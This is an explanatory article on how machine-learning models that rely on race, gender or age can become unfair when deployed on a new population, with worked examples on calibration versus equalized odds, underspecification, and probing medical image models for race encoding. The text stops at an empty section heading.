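# When a model that relies on race or gender is used on a new population: how fairness fails and how to test for it

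## Protected attributes, shortcuts and fairness in a new population

Hospitals and lenders use machine-learning models to predict, for example, who has a disease or who will repay a loan. These models learn from records of past cases, and their predictions can depend on anything that correlated with the outcome in those records, including race, gender and age. This becomes a problem when a model is used on a new population, where a group difference found in the old records may be smaller, absent or reversed.

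Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own records to choose which patients to call in for a check for undiagnosed high blood pressure. Among its patients, the condition is more common in Black people than in White people, so the model learns to raise its risk estimate slightly for every Black patient and lower it slightly for every White patient. This makes the estimates more accurate for this hospital's patients, and the model passes the hospital's fairness check. A hospital in another country then installs the model. There, the condition is less common among Black patients than at the first hospital, and more common among White patients. The model still makes the same adjustments, so it overstates the risk of Black patients and understates that of White patients, and some White patients with high blood pressure are never called in.

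Real models have become less fair when used on new patients. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions on cases from two US states. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on cases from those states, but by up to 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The two sets differed in the patients' ages, the mix of diseases and the photographs, so the model's use of age as a clue is only one possible cause of the larger gap.

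### Terms

The first hospital's patients are the *source population*, whose data the developers used to train and first test the model. The second hospital's patients are the *target population*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two populations in who the people are, how their data look or how often the outcome occurs. Race, gender and age are *protected attributes*, characteristics that should not lead to worse treatment and that the law often protects. A *proxy* is a feature from which a model can infer a protected attribute it was not given. For example, a postcode may hint at race.

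A *shortcut* is a link between a feature and the outcome that helps a model predict in the source population but may not hold elsewhere. It need not involve a protected attribute. For example, a model can use signs of which hospital took an X-ray to predict disease. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes shortcut learning as a common reason why image models with high average accuracy are brittle when the data change.

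*Encoding* means that someone could read the attribute from a model's internal representation, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. *Reliance* means that the model uses the attribute, given or inferred, to make its predictions. A doctor may notice that a patient is old without letting it affect the diagnosis, and a network can likewise encode age without that information affecting its output. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) stress in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that encoding alone does not prove reliance.

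### Why deleting the column is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the remedy of removing race or gender from the data before training, because other features usually contain the same information indirectly. They call this remedy "fairness through unawareness".

Even routine vital signs can carry information about a patient's race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish 844 Black from 844 White intensive-care patients, matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Their tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the signal came from the pulse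 oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen through the skin. Skin colour can affect its readings, so the models were partly picking up a property of the device. In a separate comparison without blood pressure, the AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with oxygen values from an arterial line.

An AUROC of 0.74 is a long way from certainty, and how good the proxies are depends on the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict sex, age, race or skin type from several kinds of medical image. For sex the AUROC ran from 0.642 on photographs of the back of the eye to 0.986 on chest X-rays. (Networks can read race from scans too, as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed, though human experts are not thought capable of it.) Jones and Glocker also explain why this matters for prediction. Write $x$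 for a person's features, $y$ for the outcome and $a$ for the group. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

The best prediction from a person's features is a weighted average of the predictions for each group, where the weights are the probabilities that the person belongs to each group given those features. If the features reveal the group almost perfectly, one weight is close to 1, and the model can apply a separate rule to each group even without a race or gender column in the data. If the features reveal little about the group, the weights are nearly the same for everyone.

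Removing race from a model's inputs can change its predictions even when overall performance stays nearly the same. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two versions of a network on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, one with race as an input and one without. Their AUROCs were practically identical, at 0.839 and 0.838. Yet adding race raised the predicted chance of admission for White patients by 1.9 percentage points on average, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have missed that one of the models relied on race. This kind of comparison also cannot show that the model without race as an input doesn't rely on it, since that model may still infer race from the remaining inputs.

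### Measuring fairness between two groups

Testing whether a model treats groups differently requires counting its errors in each group. For example, a hypothetical model flags people as probably ill in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill but not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy but flagged | 100 | 160 |
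| Healthy and not flagged | 400 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of ill people whom the model flags. It flags 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B, so the rate is 80% in both. The *false-negative rate* is the share of ill people it misses, which is the remaining 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy people it flags. It flags 100 of 500 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B, so this rate is 20% in both. A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in a stated measure, such as one of these rates. Here the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rate are both zero. If the model had caught only 70% of the ill people in group B, the gap in true-positive rate would be 10 percentage points.

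Hardt and colleagues introduced *equalized odds*, which a model satisfies if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group. Formally, the prediction is independent of the group given the true outcome. They also define a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, which requires equal rates only among people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

*Demographic parity* instead requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes. The model in the table fails because it flags 500 people in group A and 320 in group B. A perfect model would also fail, since it would flag only the people who are ill, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and also point out that a lender could meet demographic parity by accepting well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the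 other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity is an odd goal for diagnosis when the disease really is more common in one group.

*Calibration by group* requires risk scores to match the rate of the outcome within each group. Of the people in a group who are given a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if the same score stands for different risks in different groups, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat the groups differently.

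### Why equalized odds and calibration conflict

The model in the table satisfies equalized odds but is not calibrated. Of the 500 people it flags in group A, 400 (80%) are ill, compared with 160 of the 320 (50%) it flags in group B. Because its error rates are the same in both groups but group B has more healthy people, a larger share of the people it flags in group B are healthy. Across both groups, 68% of flagged people are ill. A doctor who applied that figure to every flagged patient would underestimate the risk for those in group A and overestimate it for those in group B.

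One could try to repair this by making a flag mean 80% in group B as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that governs the attempt. Let $p$ be the share of a group that has the outcome (its *base rate*) and PPV, the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have it. With TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates,

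$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

For group B, $p$ is 0.2. A PPV of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.8 give a false-positive rate of 0.05, or 40 healthy people flagged instead of 160. Flagged people are now equally likely to be ill in both groups, but a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Full calibration is harder still, because the share of unflagged people who are ill must also match. In group A, that share is 20%. For group B to match both this and the 80% among flagged people, the model must flag nobody in group B, which reduces its true-positive rate there to zero.

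Chouldechova worked this out for COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. Recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, and with rates that far apart, an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both parties.

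Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for risk scores. Their requirement on errors is that the average score among ill people is the same in each group, and so is the average score among healthy people. A calibrated score can meet this requirement only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even approximate versions of these conditions can hold together only when the data are close to one of those two cases. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that the conflict persists even if only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match across groups.

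Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict, but the theorems that establish this apply only when a single output must meet both conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no decisions based on them, which can sometimes be achieved together. A cruder method is to set a separate cut-off for each group, though two people with the same calibrated risk may then get different decisions because they belong to different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, notes that this method can equalise error rates, and that whether the tradeoff is right depends on the purpose of the decision.

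### Real links and spurious ones

None of these measures can settle whether a model should use an attribute, and sometimes it should. Sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it would perform worse in every population. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly of chest X-rays, says that in such cases developers should aim to match the model's reliance on the attribute to its true causal effect. Giving sex too much weight would still do harm, because the model would miss breast cancer in men.

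In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) offer a rough test, which is to ask whether the link between a protected attribute and a disease would still exist if the model were used in a setting free of bias. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would. Older people will be at higher risk in the next hospital too, and a model forced to ignore age would do worse. Their contrasting example is a skin clinic that patients of some racial groups have trouble reaching. The data include only patients who reach the clinic, so the recorded rate of disease differs by race because of unequal access, and that link would disappear if access were equal.

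An attribute can also be tied to how a disease looks. Some of these links are biological, as when breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast density differs. Others come from policy, as when patients in districts that refer late for ultrasound show more advanced disease. The attribute can also affect the labels. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others. A legitimate link and an unfair one can look identical in the data. Jones and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can separate them without outside knowledge of how the data came about, and some of that knowledge is ethical judgement.

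Race often predicts disease, but this seems to be largely because it stands in for unrecorded living conditions, which vary by place. *An international comparative study of blood pressure* (Cooper, Wolf-Maier and colleagues, 2005) compared surveys, mostly from the 1990s, covering 85,000 people. Among US adults aged 35 to 64, 44.0% of Black people and 26.8% of White people had high blood pressure, so a model trained on those data would learn to associate being Black with higher risk. But the rate was 13.5% in Nigeria and 28.6% in Jamaica, compared with 55.3% in Germany. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, use the term *dependence shift* when the link between attribute and outcome differs between source and target in this way.

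Comparisons between countries mix many causes, and Cooper and colleagues say that their data cannot settle whether some groups are inherently more susceptible. Variation within one racial category in one country is harder to dismiss. *Cardiovascular Disease Burden among African Migrants* reports US rates of 23% among African-born people and 37.8% among African Americans. In Europe, migrants from sub-Saharan Africa have higher rates than the host population overall, but the rate was 19.0% among Somali men in Finland and 36.0% among Finnish men. A Finnish hospital with many Somali patients would resemble the second hospital in the opening example.

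*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes a Baltimore study that tried to hold living conditions fixed by choosing two adjoining census tracts where Black and White residents lived side by side with similar incomes and schooling. Racial differences in high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity among women vanished or shrank substantially, as Dean, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults*. But two tracts in one city are limited evidence, and *Neighborhood Disinvestment and Racial Disparities in Early Hypertension Onset Among Women* found that Black women developed high blood pressure earlier than White women regardless of how well off the neighbourhood was. The researchers point to discrimination, which living in a better-off neighbourhood does not remove. If they are right, living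 conditions still explain much of the difference, but a model would need far more data than a patient's postcode to replace race with the causes it stands in for. Until the model has that data, the weight it puts on race reflects local circumstances, and there is no reason to expect the same weight to be right somewhere else.

Deciding whether to use a model on a new population takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to check whether the model relies on the protected attribute, whether given as an input or inferred from other data. The second is a *transfer test*, in which the evaluator runs the unchanged model on the target population, reports the results for each group and compares them with those from the source population. If a fairness gap has changed, the evaluator has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because a different rate of disease and a different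 scanner call for different repairs. The last step is to repair the model or choose another.

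## How reliance on an attribute becomes unfair after a move

### Why training picks up the attribute

Training adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible on the source data. Suppose two patients have the same test result, but one belongs to a group in which the illness is three times as common. A model that takes the group into account will be right more often, so training favours it, whether or not the groups differ in the same way in other populations.

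A model can come to rely on race or gender when the features that hold everywhere predict the outcome only partly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that the classifier with the fewest errors then cannot ignore a less dependable feature that adds information. Most medical tests leave room for such a feature to add information, because some ill people get normal results and some healthy people get abnormal ones.

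Models also learn to use unreliable features that they don't need. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate images of the first five digits from those of the other five. They prepared the data so that the digit alone could perfectly separate the two classes, then added a feature that imitated a background colour and tended to match the class. In the test images, the colour always pointed to the wrong class. The more closely the colour had matched the class in training, the lower the test accuracy was.

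They trace this to two causes. One is geometric: the classifier can use colour to sort the many images where it matches the label, and use the digit's shape only to correct the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than learning to sort every image by shape. The other is the time training takes: the classifier gives weight to colour early on, because colour is right for most images, and further training removes that weight only very slowly.

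A model's reliance on a feature also depends on how easily it can learn that feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, the share of cases in which it points to the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. A column that records race or sex is about as available as a feature can be. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the outcome grows, so the two properties are connected.

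More data sometimes helps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that with enough examples a network will switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature that predicts better, although in other cases extra data lets it learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable. But if the attribute does add information in the source population, more data from that population only reinforces the model's reliance on it.

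### A worked example

Suppose a measurement $x$ is normally distributed with mean +1 and variance 1 among people with an illness, and with mean −1 and variance 1 among healthy people. These distributions are the same in groups A and B, which are equal in size. In the source population, 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, so the pooled prevalence is 20%.

A value of $x$ is $e^{2x}$ times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one (the ratio of the two normal curves). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is ill are this ratio multiplied by the odds before the measurement. With $p$ for the prevalence, and taking logarithms,

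$$\text{log-odds of illness} = 2x + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A *group-aware* model uses each group's own prevalence for $p$, while a *group-blind* model uses the pooled 20% for everyone. Each is the best possible model given the information it uses. Both flag a person when the log-odds exceed 0, meaning the person is more likely ill than healthy according to the model. The prevalence term is −0.85 for group A, −2.20 for group B and −1.39 for the pooled population. Halving these values and changing their sign gives the cut-offs on $x$.

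| | Group-aware, group A | Group-aware, group B | Group-blind, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a person if $x$ exceeds | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| True-positive rate | 71.8% | 46.1% | 62.1% |
| False-positive rate | 7.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

The overall error rate is the miss rate times the share of people who are ill, plus the false alarm rate times the share who are healthy. For the group-aware model, this is 0.3 × 28.2% + 0.7 × 7.7%, or 13.9%, in group A and 7.0% in group B. The average across the two groups is 10.4%. The group-blind model errs on 14.5% of group A and 7.9% of group B, an average of 11.2%. The group-aware model is more accurate for both groups, so any developer who selects on accuracy will choose it.

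The group-aware model also passes a fairness check based on calibration by group. The group-blind model fails that check, because when it gives a risk of 20%, the true risk is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. The results are reversed for equalized odds. The group-blind model has no gap between the groups, while the group-aware model finds 72% of the ill people in group A and only 46% in group B.

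*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) derives this split for the general case. When groups differ only in how common the outcome is, the best model that uses the group is calibrated by group but may not satisfy equalized odds. The best model that doesn't use the group satisfies equalized odds but may not be calibrated by group. These results are about the best possible models, so too little data or poor training cannot explain the split.

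AUROC would not reveal any of this, because both models rank people within a group by $x$ alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for either model in either group. Real chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 of them and found no significant race difference in AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from one hospital. But on the same dataset, the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Unlike in the worked example, the share of true cases that the models caught did not differ significantly by race.

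### After the move

Now a hospital uses both models on a target population where the prevalences are reversed, 10% in group A and 30% in group B. Everything else stays the same, including the distribution of $x$ among ill and healthy people and the pooled prevalence of 20%.

| Share of people misclassified | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, source | 13.9% | 7.0% | 10.4% |
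| Group-aware, target | 9.8% | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| Group-blind, source | 14.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Group-blind, target | 7.9% | 14.5% | 11.2% |

The group-aware model is now the worse of the two for both groups, but its true-positive and false-positive rates have not changed. These rates depend only on the cut-offs and on how $x$ is distributed among ill people and among healthy people, all of which are the same as before. The gap in true-positive rate is 26 points in both the source and the target, so a hospital that compared only this gap before and after the move would conclude that nothing had changed.

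The model is no longer calibrated in the target population. Suppose it assigns a person in group B a risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It calculated those odds by multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by the evidence from $x$, so the evidence contributes a factor of 2.25. In the target population, the correct prior odds are 3 to 7, and 2.25 × 3/7 gives odds of about 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. In group A, the same stated risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 6%.

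The argument for the gap also no longer holds. In the source, one could defend the higher cut-off for group B because a person there needed a higher $x$ before illness became more likely than not. One could still object that ill people in group B were more likely to be missed because others in their group were healthy, but the cut-off did follow the risk. In the target, group B still has the higher cut-off, although its members are now more likely to be ill than people in the other group with the same $x$. Of every 1,000 people in group B, 300 are now ill. The model finds 138 of them, whereas a model with the correct prevalences would find 215.

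The group-aware model can lose its advantage even if the link between group and illness doesn't reverse. If illness were equally common in both groups, at 20%, the group-aware model would err 12.0% of the time and the group-blind model 11.2%. With the pooled prevalence held at 20%, the two models have the same error rate when the difference in prevalence between the groups has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 10.

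The group-blind model's steady 11.2% follows from a theorem in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022). If a model's predictions are independent of the attribute once the true outcome is known, its average error is the same in all targets where only the link between attribute and outcome changes. This independence is equalized odds, applied to the scores as well as to the yes-or-no decisions. The guarantee covers only this kind of shift and does not extend to calibration by group. When the group-blind model predicts a 20% risk in the target, the actual risk is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, so the prediction is wrong for both groups, though less so than with 6% and 49%.

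Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, built a similar situation from real chest X-rays. They took 21,232 X-ray studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality, and left many healthy women out of the training data so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men made up 90% of the healthy ones. As a result, about 79% of the women in the training data had pneumonia, compared with 5% of the men. They then made six test sets, varying the 90% figure from 95% down to 10%.

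Makar and D'Amour compared an ordinary network with one trained to avoid depending on sex. The ordinary network did best on X-rays with the same mix as the training data, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. The other network did worse on the training mix and better on the mixes least like it. Makar and D'Amour conclude that the familiar tradeoff between fairness and performance depends on where one measures performance. Equalized odds lowers accuracy in the source population, but no tradeoff remains if the aim is the best performance that stays constant as the link changes. Few hospitals would have a skew as strong as the one in this experiment, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary practice.

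### When the proxy stops matching the group

In the next variant, the prevalences stay at their source values, 30% and 10%, but the model has no column for the group. It infers the group from a proxy that matched group membership perfectly in the source. In the target, the proxy leads the model to treat 40% of group A as members of group B. This could happen if the proxy was a quirk of a device, like the oximeter readings that helped models tell Black from White patients, and the new hospital uses a different device.

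For the 40% of group A who are misread, the model applies a cut-off of 1.10 instead of 0.42. The true-positive rate in group A becomes 0.6 × 71.8% + 0.4 × 46.1%, or 61.5%, so the model finds about 184 of the group's 300 ill people instead of 215. Overall error rises from 10.4% to 11.2%, so the model is no longer more accurate than the group-blind one. By the same arithmetic as before, a misread person with a stated risk of 20% has an actual risk of 49%.

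The gap between the groups has narrowed from 26 points to 15, but only because the model now misses more ill people in group A. Group B's results have not changed. A report that gave the gap without each group's rate would make this look like an improvement.

Even the average for group A understates the harm to the people the model gets wrong, because they bear all of it. They might be Black patients who live in mostly White districts. A hospital that analysed its results by race alone would not identify them.

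### When the signal weakens for one group

The group-blind model can also miss more ill people in one group than in the other after a move, although it looked safe in the earlier variants. The last variant uses the source prevalences and a correct record of the group, but the illness shows up less clearly in group B, where the mean of $x$ among ill people is now +0.5 instead of +1. Healthy people are unchanged. The model still flags anyone with $x$ above 0.69, so it now finds only 42.3% of the ill people in group B, against 62.1% in group A, a gap of about 20 points.

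Some diseases look different in different groups. Makar and D'Amour's results assume that the attribute and the disease do not interact much in producing the image. As a counterexample, they give heart conditions, which look very different on an electrocardiogram in a child and in an adult. Pfohl and colleagues call such differences *presentation shift*, and in their analysis even the best model cannot be expected to satisfy equalized odds under it, with or without access to the group.

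The gap in true-positive rate between groups A and B, in percentage points, now looks like this for all the cases:

| | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 25.7 | 0 |
| Prevalences swapped | 25.7 | 0 |
| Proxy misreads 40% of group A | 15.4 | 0 |
| Weaker signal in group B | 44.3 | 19.7 |

In the two cases where reliance on the group does new harm, the gap stays the same or shrinks, so an unchanged gap does not rule out reliance. The gap grows only when the signal weakens, and then by a similar amount in both models (18.6 and 19.7 points). An evaluator who saw the gap widen by 19 points after a move could not tell from that alone whether the hospital's model relied on the group.

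*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that earlier audits of medical image models checked whether the models encoded an attribute or performed differently between groups, but not whether their disease predictions used it.

The cause of the gap limits the ways to fix it. The group-blind model doesn't use the group, so removing the attribute isn't an option. The hospital could lower the cut-off for group B alone to find 62% of the ill people in that group again, but this would require using the attribute and would raise the group's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 11.6%. The alternative is a measurement that works better in group B.

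### Models that are equally good in the source

In the worked example, one model is at least more accurate than the other on the source data. Often the candidate models are equally accurate there. For example, one model might read the group from a recorded column, while another infers it from the proxy that matches perfectly in the source. The two make identical predictions for every source patient, so no amount of source data can distinguish them. But in the target where the proxy misreads 40% of group A, one finds 71.8% of the ill people in that group and the other finds 61.5%.

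D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. Some of those models may be sound, but the procedure has no way to select them over the others. The paper distinguishes this from the failure in the worked example, where the most accurate model on source data has to use the misleading link.

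They trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. After confirming that the copies did about equally well on source data, they ran *stress tests*, evaluations designed to expose a particular behaviour. A stress test may involve reporting results separately for each group, using data from a different population, or changing one thing about an input to see whether the prediction changes.

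In the test closest to a change of population, the researchers used genetic data from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 models that predict eye pressure. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each model used a different selection of near-interchangeable ones. All the models performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". A model's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both.

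The clearest evidence about reliance on a protected attribute came from 100 versions of BERT, a language model then in wide use, which researchers trained to score how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then used each version to compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They measured how strongly the version's tendency to match an occupation with women correlated with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Accuracy did not reliably predict how much a version relied on gender, so a developer could have had the same accuracy with weaker stereotypes, but only by testing for them.

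The evidence from medical imaging was more limited. Among ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more between versions within some skin types than it did overall. Of the four skin types tested, only type IV appeared to show more variation than chance would produce (p = 0.03), and the researchers described this result as exploratory. The result was firmer for ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, but it concerned cameras, not patients. These versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two versions that were almost equally well calibrated on every familiar camera type had clearly different calibration on the new one.

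Later work has mostly studied this under the name *model multiplicity*. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "fairness multiplicity" for the case in which similarly accurate models satisfy different fairness criteria, or the same one to different degrees. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), models trained on different samples of the COMPAS reoffending data had roughly similar overall error, but their error rates for White and non-White defendants varied widely. Some models were unfair to one group and some to the other. The average over all of them was close to fair, but a jurisdiction normally uses one model, which may be unfair to the people it scores. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from an equally accurate set may discriminate much more than the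 least discriminatory one available.

A developer who picks the copy that scores slightly higher on source data may get the one that does worse on the target. Models that do better in the source often do better elsewhere too, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes conditions under which this relation reverses. In an experiment with coloured digits, where colour was a shortcut, source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong. When many were wrong, the models that were more accurate in the source were less accurate in the target. The reversal did not appear when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Medical labels often contain errors, so the same reversal could occur in hospital models.

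The problem also occurs in models newer than those of 2020. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a modern speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the source recordings had the highest.

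Fairness also varied between seeds. On a dataset that records speakers' ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and that rate differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst seeds. The usual margin of error for a single version, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

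In the speech study, how strongly the system compressed the audio affected the gaps by age and gender more than the choice of seed did. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech also reduced the effect of the seed on most measures, though not all. Ginjala and colleagues used their results to set a rough threshold for comparing systems. They divided the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups by the overall error rate. If two systems have each had a single training run on the 460 hours, their figures must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what a change of seed could produce.

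## Checking whether a model uses race or gender

If race or gender is a recorded input, a developer can change the entry and see whether the prediction changes, or train the model with and without it, as Licoppe and colleagues did. Neither check helps when the model infers the attribute from other data, such as a chest X-ray. The developer then has to examine or alter the model's internal features, which requires only source data.

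Some methods detect only whether a model encodes race or gender. Others come closer to measuring reliance by changing that encoding and measuring how the predictions change.

### Probing

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The *backbone* turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*. The *prediction layer* then computes a weighted sum of these features for each disease. A probe tests whether the features contain an attribute:

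1. Train the network to detect disease in the usual way.
2. Remove the prediction layer and freeze the backbone, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Train a new prediction layer to predict the attribute from the frozen features.
4. Measure how well the new layer does on patients it has not seen.

Interest in probing medical models for race began with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), by Judy Gichoya and colleagues. In most of that study, the researchers trained networks to predict self-reported race directly. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays and stayed above 0.91 on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers found no simple explanation. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, from the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65.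 Networks could still recognise race after filtering removed so much of the image that radiologists could not tell it was an X-ray.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, also reports a probe. The researchers trained a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and trained a new layer to predict race. The new layer's AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to pick up cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The published paper also says that models "appear to make use of" race, but adds that the study did not establish any new disparities. A probe cannot support the conclusion that disease models use race, because the new layer predicts race with weights that the disease model never had.

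Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explained the problem by comparing two tasks, sorting objects by colour and sorting them by shape. They described three scenarios:

- **A.** Colour depends on one feature and shape on another. A model trained on colour has no use for the shape feature, and a probe for shape fails.
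- **B.** Both tasks need the same features but combine them differently. A probe for shape succeeds, although shape plays no part in sorting by colour.
- **C.** The two tasks combine the features in much the same way, so a model that sorts by colour also sorts by shape.

In a simple example of scenario B, a disease model computes its score as $x_1 + x_2$, and a patient's sex determines whether $x_1 - x_2$ is positive or negative. A probe can learn the weights 1 and −1 and predict sex perfectly, but a man and a woman with the same sum still get the same disease score.

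A successful probe rules out scenario A but cannot distinguish B from C. The model's predictions depend on the attribute only in C. A higher AUROC doesn't help separate them, since the probe has a perfect AUROC in this example of B. Glocker and colleagues compare probing to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

They then showed that a positive result can mean little. They probed four backbones for race on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two of the backbones had never learned to detect disease. One came from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other had random weights.

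| Backbone | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, trained on White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to detect race in them. Yet its features predicted race about as well as the disease models' features did. An AUROC of 0.78 therefore reflects what a newly trained layer can extract from almost any description of an X-ray. Anyone who probes a model should also probe an unrelated network for comparison. In this study, a network trained to predict race and sex alongside disease scored about 0.17 higher on race than the probes did, so the disease models could have encoded race much more strongly than they did.

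*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) defines encoding as the ability to decode group membership better than chance, and notes that this depends on the evaluation dataset as well as the model. A probe may also detect something correlated with the attribute rather than the attribute itself. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well to the other institution, and seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

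*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) provides further evidence that models can encode information without using it. It describes an experiment on synthetic brain scans, where researchers knew which signals were present because they had put them there. The network encoded some signals that it did not use for its main task.

### Resampling the test set

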